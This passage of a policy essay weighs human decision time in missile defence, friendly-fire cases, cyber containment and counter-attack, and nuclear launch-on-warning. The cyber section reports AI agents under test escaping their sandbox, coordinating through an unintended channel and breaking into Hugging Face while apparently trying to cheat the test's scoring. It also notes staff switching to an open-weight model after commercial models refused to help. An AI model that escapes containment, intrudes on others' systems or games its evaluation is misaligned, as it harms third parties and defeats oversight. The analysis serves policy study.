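where the 20 seconds account for the time spent getting up to speed. That gives 400 kilometres in 120 seconds and 280 in 90. Coverage depends on the square of the reach, so each interceptor covers about half the area and the defence needs about twice as many. The study's fuller calculation gives 2.25 times as many.

By the same approximation, a five-second wait would add about 11%, or some 170 interceptors. At about $20 million to $32 million each, based on the study's cost estimates, these would cost roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. A thirty-second wait would cost $40 billion to $65 billion. Cheaper rockets could reduce these sums a great deal. These figures are for stopping a single missile. For ten launched together, the study estimates 16,000 interceptors without decision time and 36,000 with it.

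A state can gain time for a human decision by putting more interceptors in orbit. Interceptors based on ships or drones give it less flexibility. If a solid-fuel missile were launched from north-central North Korea, taking 30 seconds to decide would leave no place where the study's fastest interceptor could be stationed safely and still reach the missile in time.

Wright reaches a similar result by calculating how heavy the interceptors have to be. He examines Brilliant Swarms, a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for up to 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kilograms each. If the satellites were evenly spaced and fired as soon as they could, each would need to weigh about 855 kilograms to catch a solid-fuel missile in its boost phase. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision would raise that to 2,490 kilograms, mostly because of the extra fuel.

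He also argues that waiting lets the defence learn more about the missile, a reason unrelated to human oversight. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the missile travels less than 10 kilometres, and the defence can tell little about its type or target. By 75 seconds, it has travelled about 70 kilometres and its first stage has burned out, so the defence can confirm whether it uses solid fuel. Few interceptors are in range at any moment, and a defence that fires early may waste one on a missile that was never a serious threat.

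Booz Allen's presenters appeared to argue that AI tracking would allow very early firing. Wright doubts that this would be effective even if it were possible, because an early shot needs more fuel to correct its course. The American Physical Society is a little more open to the idea, saying that machine learning and better sensors might add some time, though nobody has measured how much. An attacker could easily cancel that gain with faster-burning missiles. According to Wright, Defense Department studies have shown that missiles could burn out in less than a minute, which would leave almost no time after the 45 seconds needed to find a firing solution.

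A defender might be able to fire at once and have people review the detected launch during the interceptor's flight, steering the interceptor away if the launch turned out to be harmless. That would give them up to two minutes without requiring more satellites. But every false alarm would use up an interceptor, and Russia or China might see the interceptor's launch and misunderstand it.

### Friendly aircraft and an airliner

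In March and April 2003, during the Iraq war, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile that appeared to be diving at the battery. The Patriot crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

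The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. Viteznik, who proposed the five-second minimum, gives a Patriot operator that year ten seconds or less, though the two figures may describe different engagements. More time would probably have saved this aircraft. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

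It is less clear whether a hold before launch would have saved the F/A-18. The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the order that readied the launchers also fired them because they were in automatic mode. A hold would have given the crew a chance to notice that the system was about to fire, but they might not have recognised that the track was false. Against a real ballistic missile, the same hold could have been fatal.

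A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main phase of the war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and stopped nearly all of them. Patriot's designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, and its crews had learned to trust the software. With thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, misclassifying a small share of them was enough to cause these deaths. The task force recommended more human oversight and control of the system's major actions.

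On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas about seven minutes earlier, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and broadcasting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

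Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. The crew had formed an idea of what was coming and read the display to fit it.

Another 30 seconds would probably not have helped unless a rule had required someone outside the argument to read the altitude aloud from the display. The captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he held off until it was about ten while the ship radioed warnings that went unanswered. The correct altitude was available on the ship the whole time.

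### Defenders who reacted too late

On the night of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The crew had known about the aircraft for many minutes, but Iraqi planes flew there often and the United States did not regard Iraq as an enemy. A lookout saw the first missile only seconds before it struck. The crew never fired a weapon or launched a decoy, and the ship's automatic Phalanx gun was on standby.

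Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation for the Navy found that the rules of engagement had allowed the captain to defend his ship. No waiting period delayed him. An Exocet takes a little over two minutes to cover 22 nautical miles, roughly the distance of the first shot, and the crew did not know about the missile for most of that time. Extra seconds would have helped only if the crew had used them to prepare. The ship would have had some chance with the gun in automatic mode, even if no one on board had noticed the missile.

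The Stark case supports exempting preparation from any waiting period. Switching on a gun's sensors, readying decoys and radioing an unknown aircraft all take time, and none of these steps kills anyone. But in the F/A-18 case, readying the weapon led to it firing, so engineers have to make sure that can't happen.

A more recent case is the attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes how an attack drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died and more than 40 others were wounded. A faster shot could easily have destroyed the friendly drone instead, but that would have done much less harm, since a drone has no crew. A rule for that base could reasonably have accepted that loss. The Patriot crew in 2003 faced the same uncertainty, but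 about an aircraft with two people in it.

### The missile question put to Anthropic

The need for speed in missile defence became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. During the negotiations, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a missile attack on the United States.

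Accounts of the exchange differ. The first to be published, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), placed it in early December 2025. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the country and the company's models could stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence.

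In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official described a January meeting where a hypothetical intercontinental missile attack came up. The official characterised the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic called the account "patently false". Its spokesman told the journalist Reed Albergotti that every version of the contract language it proposed would have let its models support missile defence.

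Michael gave his own account on a podcast in March 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In this version, the missile was Chinese and the United States had 90 seconds to respond. He said Anthropic responded to the scenario by offering an exception, and that it offered another for drone swarms. He rejected this approach because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

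This supports Anthropic on the main point, since by Michael's own account the company was willing to allow missile defence before the talks failed. It doesn't show what Amodei first said. He could have given a clumsy answer and agreed to an exception later. The different dates and missiles may mean the two men discussed the question more than once, or that people remembered one conversation differently.

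The 90-second window is plausible for some engagements. In the physicists' study, an interceptor has about that long to reach a solid-fuel missile after 30 seconds of decision time. A missile from China would fly for much longer, so the scenario has to start late in the flight or concern a particular stage of it.

The dispute confused a company's permission to use its software with an officer's approval of each interception. The company and the military can agree on permitted uses months before an attack, so getting permission takes no time during one. The military's own rules decide whether an officer must approve each interception, and neither side's contract language would have settled that. The Pentagon could have had permission for every lawful use and still required human approval, or accepted Anthropic's exception for missile defence and let the system fire by itself.

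Nobody in the dispute has defended the idea of calling the supplier during an attack, and Anthropic denies having suggested it. It would be a terrible arrangement because it would block the response until someone outside the chain of command, with no access to the sensor data, answered the phone.

Michael has a better argument about software that refuses to work. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that after the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, he worried that a guardrail or a refusal in the next operation might leave American forces at risk. A refusal by the model could stop a response that the contract allowed. The military can guard against this by testing the model on the task beforehand and keeping a backup that doesn't use it. It would need both anyway, since software can also crash.

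His complaint about exceptions is fair for a contract that has to last for decades, but it has little to do with 90-second decisions. Engineers spend months building and testing the connection between a new model and an interceptor before it can be used against an attack. That leaves time to negotiate another exception, though a supplier could still say no.

The talks ended in late February 2026. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. US forces were still using Claude in the war with Iran in early March, according to Ma.

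Anthropic sued, winning one case and losing another. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a challenge to a supply chain risk designation made under a different rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. The company said it was considering further review.

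### Does interception need a wait at all?

Michael also told the podcast that letting a machine respond to the Chinese missile would carry little risk, since it would happen in space against "something that's trying to get you". More generally, one might argue that interception needs no waiting period because it destroys only an incoming weapon, such as a rocket with nobody in it, whose owner has already decided to attack.

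Exempting missile defence from the waiting period makes sense when a grenade is about to hit a tank. Even a false alarm usually wastes only an interceptor, although its fragments can injure people nearby. The exemption is less convincing for Patriot and Aegis. It would not have protected the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, because the system had classified the aircraft as a missile.

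An air-defence unit can reduce the risk of mistakenly shooting down a crewed aircraft without delaying every shot. It could fire automatically at small, fast objects on a falling path and require human approval for anything that might have a crew. During a heavy missile attack, commanders could widen the automatic category, but they would also have to keep friendly aircraft out of the area, because a pilot with a broken transponder would be relying entirely on the classifier.

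To stop some North Korean missiles, boost-phase interceptors would have to fly over China, and any that missed could come down there or in Russia. The American Physical Society warns that firing such a system by mistake could have very serious consequences, so the system would need to identify a threatening launch with very high confidence. Even a successful shot may break the rocket but leave the warhead intact, and the warhead could then fall short and explode in China, Russia or Canada.

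The same study says that the speed and manoeuvrability of interceptors in orbit would also make them potent anti-satellite weapons that could reach every satellite, including those in the highest commonly used orbits. If the software mistook a satellite launch for an attack and destroyed the rocket, the other state would see an attack on its space programme and might reasonably wonder whether its warning satellites were next. Stein and colleagues argue that space-based interceptors would be brittle and would encourage destabilising responses from adversaries. Any shot at an object already in orbit should therefore count as escalatory and wait for human approval, whatever rule applies to missiles.

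"Left of launch" operations are the hardest to call defensive. They take place before a missile is launched, to the left of the launch on a timeline, and include cyber attacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, an opinionated magazine article, traces the first public use of the phrase to a 2014 memorandum by the heads of the US Army and Navy. A later review under the first Trump administration added attack operations to missile defence, alongside interceptors and protective measures such as hardening. Laura Grego, who co-chaired the physicists' study, objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

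Destroying one launcher before it fires may stop several missiles, and the defender does not have to intercept them in flight. But such a strike is an attack on another state's territory, and because there is no incoming weapon yet to serve as evidence, the defender has to predict what the other side will do.

AI companies offer to help with such predictions. The New Republic reports that a system from one of them, Rhombus Power, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. That overall rate doesn't show how well the system would predict something as rare as a missile launch. If it did no better there, about one warning in five would be wrong, even before allowing for the rarity of real attacks.

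The strike on the four suspected launchers discussed earlier took place before any launch. An army that has watched a launcher for days can wait hours for a second source, and it may still have several minutes after a crew begins raising a missile. After that, it may lose the chance to strike the launcher, but it can still try to intercept the missile. A rule that blocks unapproved strikes is therefore much easier to accept than one that blocks interceptors. The rule on strikes becomes harder to accept if the defender has few interceptors or expects more missiles than it can stop, which is also when commanders would be most tempted to act on a weak prediction.

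### Human control in Golden Dome

Officials have promised both human control and automation in Golden Dome. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said on 14 September 2026 that its command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. He said the system could move towards more automation as the threat accelerated. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US and Canadian air-defence command, has called for an automated network that can respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

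The Trump administration intends to maintain the pledge to keep a human in the loop for nuclear use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but the pledge does not cover interceptors.

Human control will be easiest in the first stage, which Guetlein expects to complete by 2028. That stage may consist largely of the existing ground-based interceptors in Alaska, with Patriot and THAAD batteries and some other additions, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. The Alaskan interceptors hit warheads in the middle of their flight, which leaves people minutes to decide.

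Space-based interceptors are harder to reconcile with Guetlein's promise. If a person must approve each shot in peacetime, the constellation needs enough satellites to make up for the time approval takes. A constellation of 1,600, sized to stop one solid-fuel missile by firing immediately, would have gaps if people took 30 seconds to decide. An enemy planning a surprise attack would presumably launch while the system was still in its peacetime mode. The government would therefore have to pay for more interceptors, accept the gaps or let the system fire automatically in peacetime too.

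Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme and write from the industry's point of view, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated and what happens if an adversary learns what makes the system switch. They recommend writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them, and cite Israel's civil defence authority, which can issue a warning within seconds of a radar detection with no human involved. This is a good model for preparation but a weaker one for firing, because a mistaken siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a mistaken launch can bring down an aircraft.

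The decision to switch to automatic firing can wait much longer than the decision to fire any single shot. Tensions usually build over hours or days, so rules could require a senior officer to approve the switch, record the evidence for it and renew it at fixed intervals. If nobody renewed it, the system would go back to human approval. A surprise attack would still arrive before anyone had made the switch. That risk may be acceptable against a single missile from North Korea but less so against a large salvo.

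Golden Dome's first large tests checked command software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). But when Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contracts awarded so far, they found none for the rules that would govern how a detection leads to a shot.

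## Cyber defence: containing an attack and striking back

A state under cyberattack can contain the intruder inside its own network, for example by cutting an infected laptop off from the other machines or revoking a stolen password. It can also counter-attack by disabling computers outside its network, such as the server that sends the intruder's commands.

Mistakes in containment usually do little harm and are easy to undo. If security software isolates a laptop by mistake, its owner loses an hour of work before the help desk restores the connection. But a counter-attack on the wrong server may wipe a hospital's records or hit a state that had nothing to do with the intrusion.

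The earlier model of the air-defence unit gives a rough sense of the gap. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that wrongly isolating a laptop counts as a loss of 1 and leaving an intruder on it counts as a loss of 200. The software should isolate the laptop whenever the chance of an intruder is above about 0.5%. If a counter-attack carried the same losses as in the nuclear example, the state would have to be more than 97% sure of its target.

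### How fast attackers spread

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first entry into a network and the move to a second machine in it. The best-known figures come from CrowdStrike, a US security company that sells protection against fast attacks and so has a commercial interest in the subject. It put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest case at 27 seconds.

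A mandatory ten-minute wait before isolating a machine would use up a third of the average breakout time. In the fastest case, the wait would end more than nine minutes after the intruder had moved to another machine. Rapid7, another security vendor, notes that many response procedures still assume there will be time between the stages of an attack.

AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself, can now carry out all of these stages. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network, so the test could not show how well such a model would do against a real company, but an attack three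 months later gave much better evidence of this.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but according to OpenAI's technical report, some of them got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their test, and broke into its systems.

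Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not meant to provide, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators left much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

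The dates below come from both reports and from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze of the victim's reconstruction. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests reach the public internet |
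| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to hand over internal data |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents obtain administrator control over several groups of servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop running at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about an attack on its own systems |
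| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same incident |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents went from running their first commands on a single Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They may have been faster, since Wijk and colleagues put the first commands at around 16:00 on 11 July, less than seven hours before the agents obtained administrator control.

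11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week". Staff therefore probably understood what was happening on Monday 13 July, more than two days after the first entry. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had produced alerts during the attack, but nobody raised the alerts' priority or connected them. An AI system that sorts alerts eventually made the connection.

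A ten-minute waiting period would have made almost no difference to a response that took two days. A rule that blocked containment until a person approved it could have been disastrous, because the alerts came at a weekend and the request might have gone unanswered until Monday. If nobody has responded when the waiting period ends, containment should usually proceed.

Automatic containment might still have failed, since software that acts only on high-priority alerts would not have responded to these. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. This change seems at least as useful as faster software.

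### How the attack ended

Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and cut off the agents' network access. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working through a Modal customer's computing environment. All of this was containment or a request for help, and none of it damaged anyone else's systems.

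The defenders were also lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that the eleven agents they identified as the main coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July, a day before the lockout. They think some external process killed many of the agents, but could not establish what it was. The attack continued without the coordinators. Hugging Face recovered traces of almost 7,700 actions on the Saturday, about 3,900 on 12 July and 1,100 on 13 July.

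The lockout provoked no retaliation. One remaining agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the others that its access no longer worked. A human attacker would have realised sooner that he had been locked out and might have tried another way in, but containment gives him little reason to retaliate.

The best opportunity to stop the attack had come two weeks earlier at OpenAI. When the June alert arrived, responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using an internal system to pass messages and move around the network. Stopping the test would have delayed OpenAI's research a little. Instead, the agents' activity continued until it knocked the system out on 4 July. OpenAI then took the compromised system offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents found another way out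 the next day. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened on 20 July, it blocked the test from running anywhere and initially blocked all outbound network access from the affected research environment. These measures must have stopped plenty of harmless work, but OpenAI could resume it later.

AI refusals also hampered the investigation at Hugging Face. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attempt to hack someone. These were the kind of refusals that worried Emil Michael at the Pentagon. The staff solved the problem by switching to an open-weight model, which they could download and run on their own machines, and finished in hours work that they say would normally take days.

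### Nine days to find the attacker

On 16 July, three days after the lockout, Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered the attack. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, later said that about 17,000 attacks had come from different internet addresses, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI hack was just the beginning, Hugging Face warns*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

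The answer came partly by accident. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found some Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. The address alone would have proved little, since it could equally have meant that someone had broken into OpenAI.

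Identifying the source therefore took nine days from the first entry and a week from the end of the attack. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported for Reuters, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI did not notice the hack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted. (OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.) Attribution was easier than it would be after an attack by a hostile state, because both companies wanted to find out the truth and could talk to each other, and OpenAI investigated itself and admitted what it found.

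If a military network had suffered the same attack and an automated system had struck back on 11 July at the computer the commands came from, it would have hit the environment of the Modal customer, who had no part in the attack. The agents also used another organisation's account for storage and passed data through public websites, so they could probably have moved elsewhere. Asking Modal to close the environment cut off that route without harming the customer further.

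Finding the right computer would not have revealed the intent either. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could cheat. An officer who saw hundreds of coordinated intruders copying internal files would reasonably have suspected espionage or preparation for something worse. Schneier (2026) says in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. That seems right, and in such a crisis a government would have to decide whether to believe a foreign company that called its attack an accident.

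### When automated defence does the damage

Automatic containment can disable many computers at once if the same error reaches all of them. On 21 April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify an essential Windows file as a virus and quarantine it. Computers running Windows XP restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections, and some US hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without serious injuries.

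CrowdStrike caused a much larger failure on 19 July 2024. At 04:09 UTC, it sent a faulty data file to the security software on its customers' Windows computers, which crashed when the software read the file. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The update was therefore much harder to undo than the isolation of a laptop.

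CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent this kind of data file to everyone at once. If it had sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour before continuing, it would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company began releasing these files in stages afterwards.

A staged release is a waiting period that needs little human judgment. The new information comes from the first machines to receive the update, and a crash is unambiguous. The other 99% go without the update for an hour, which would have been harmless here because the file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The delay would matter more for an update that blocks an attack already spreading around the world. The company could then shorten the wait to ten minutes, because a fault of this kind shows up almost immediately.

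Attackers can also turn automatic blocking against the defender. An intruder who makes hostile traffic appear to come from a hospital's main supplier may cause the hospital's software to block the supplier. In a military network, an intruder might try to make a healthy radar computer look infected just before an air raid.

Automatic isolation therefore suits machines that the organisation can do without for a few hours. A computer that runs a radar, an interceptor battery or a hospital ventilator needs different treatment, such as a backup that takes over before the software disconnects it. If there is no backup, a person should approve the disconnection, even though the intruder may spread in the meantime. Measures that affect thousands of machines should go out in stages if there is time.

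### Who may order a US counter-attack

The US military carries out offensive cyber operations through Cyber Command, under authority from the president. A federal statute (10 U.S.C. 394) affirms that the defense secretary may conduct operations in cyberspace, including clandestine ones, when properly authorised.

Presidents have differed over how much to delegate in advance. Barack Obama's directive of 2012 required several agencies to review proposed operations and the president to approve those with significant consequences. In 2018, Donald Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The government has kept the text secret, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allows the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations. In November 2022, CyberScoop reported that President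 Biden was about to leave most of that delegation in place.

Congress added its own authorisation in the defence act for 2019, covering Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If the president and the defence secretary determine that one of these countries is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyber attacks against the United States, they may order Cyber Command to take proportionate action in foreign networks. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation, so the requirement does not delay the operation.

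These public rules set no minimum time for reviewing a counter-attack. The delegations are secret, so as of 2026 outsiders can't tell whether any of them would let software choose and strike a target without a further human decision. This gap matters more than the lack of a specified number of seconds in the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, because a cyber counter-attack can cross several borders before anyone reviews it.

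Private companies have no such authority. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer, even if that computer is attacking yours. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in the House in 2017 and again in 2019 but never passed, would have relaxed the ban for some measures against an attacker's machines. A company would first have had to notify the FBI and wait for an acknowledgement, which would have confirmed only that the notice had arrived, not that the company had the right target.

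### Should a counter-attack wait?

The main argument for striking back quickly is that containment protects one network at a time. An attacker who loses access to one hospital can move on to the next, and each hospital has to detect the attack and respond separately. Some attacks flood a network from outside with so much traffic that nobody else can reach it, and isolating a machine doesn't stop them.

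The Hugging Face case gives this argument some support. After Hugging Face locked the agents out, agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July. The activity stopped for good only when OpenAI shut down the tests, and later the models, at the source. But OpenAI owned the computers and acted voluntarily, so the case supports finding the owner quickly more strongly than it supports breaking in.

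Real counter-attacks have also had limited effects. In autumn 2020, Cyber Command disrupted Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. US officials told *The Washington Post* that they did not expect to dismantle it permanently. Even a temporary interruption can be valuable, for example during an election, but in such cases the state usually knows the date early enough to review the plan first.

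A short wait also matters less when an attack takes a long time to prepare. To disable a well-protected system, an attacker normally needs to know its weaknesses and already have some access to it, which can take weeks or months to arrange. An extra hour of review adds little to that. The hour may matter much more when Cyber Command has everything ready and the opponent is about to change passwords or move to another server.

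The main argument for delay is that the first suspicion is often wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into unclassified US military computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. After about three weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California, who had help from a young Israeli. An immediate counter-attack on the apparent source would have hit a company in a friendly state.

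Attackers can also plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. About two weeks later, *The Washington Post* reported that US intelligence blamed Russian military intelligence. An automated system that struck back within seconds based on those traces would have retaliated against North Korea, as the Russians presumably wanted.

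In 2014, Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, told *Wired* about a secret National Security Agency programme called MonsterMind, which he said would detect and block foreign cyber attacks and could also strike back automatically. He objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent third countries, which a counter-attack could then hit. The agency has never confirmed his account, but his objection applies to any automatic counter-attack.

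An AI agent that carries out the counter-attack could also move beyond its target. Sophos, a security vendor, points out that authorising a model to attack one's own systems does not limit where it goes. OpenAI had authorised a test inside an isolated environment, and its agents ended up in another company's systems. A military agent sent to disable one foreign server might similarly spread to civilian machines on the same network, and the state under attack would probably not accept that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

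A waiting period for counter-attacks should be long enough to complete specific checks. An hour would rarely be enough to identify the attacker, since that took nine days in the Hugging Face case and about three weeks in 1998. It may be enough to find out who owns the computer to be attacked, what else runs on it and whether the hosting company can switch it off. If those checks are incomplete when the period ends, the counter-attack should stay blocked while containment continues. The defender will miss some chances to stop an attack as a result. If many people would die because of the delay, as when an attacker is shutting down a city's hospitals, a senior official could approve the strike early, but software should not be allowed to do so.

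The most dangerous mistake would be to enter a system connected to nuclear weapons. James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, argued in 2018 that states increasingly use the same satellites and communication networks for conventional and nuclear forces. A US operator might break into a foreign military network to stop a cyber attack and find that the network also carries warnings of missile launches. The other side may be unable to tell whether the operator wants to read the data, stop the attack or disable the warning system before a nuclear strike.

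In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States listed attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead it to consider using nuclear weapons. Other nuclear states may well think the same way. If one of them discovered an intrusion in its warning network during a crisis, its leaders might have to judge the next alarm without knowing whether the intruder had caused it or whether the network could still detect a real attack.

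## Launch on warning: the minutes available and the record of false alarms

A leader who doubts a missile warning could wait to see whether any warheads arrive. The main reason to act sooner is that some of the country's own weapons might not survive the wait. US intercontinental missiles sit in fixed silos whose locations Russia knows, and a warhead that lands close enough can destroy the missile inside. Launch on warning means firing these missiles before the incoming warheads can reach them.

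The president and the command system are vulnerable too. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy a large part of the country's ground-based sensors and command posts. The United States would then depend mostly on the aircraft that had taken off in time.

Another argument for keeping the option to launch on warning is deterrence. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* (2021) quotes Robert Scher, an assistant secretary of defense under President Obama, who said that an enemy can't be certain of destroying the silo missiles if the president may fire them before the attack lands. But nobody can recall the missiles after launch if the warning turns out to be false.

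### From detection to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute what would happen after a Russian missile launch. Bruce Blair had been a missile launch officer and campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. His timeline refers to Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects the heat of the rocket engines |
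| 4 | Warning teams report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and call his advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president and recommends a response |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | He tells the Pentagon war room what he has chosen and proves his identity with a code |
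| 18–20 | The war room writes and sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Missiles leave the silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch |

When the president receives his briefing, the only evidence comes from satellites. The ground radars report while he is deliberating. Blair notes that senior advisers such as the secretary of defense sometimes fail to join the president's call in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

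Mistakes can also happen after the president's decision. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Giving the president more time would not prevent that kind of error, which crews could catch only by checking the authentication codes.

### Seven minutes or two

Blair's timeline gives the president about seven minutes to decide. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert, puts the figure at two to three minutes "at best" in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. He starts with a missile flight of about thirty minutes and subtracts the time needed to establish that an attack is under way, including checking for a false alarm, and the time needed to launch.

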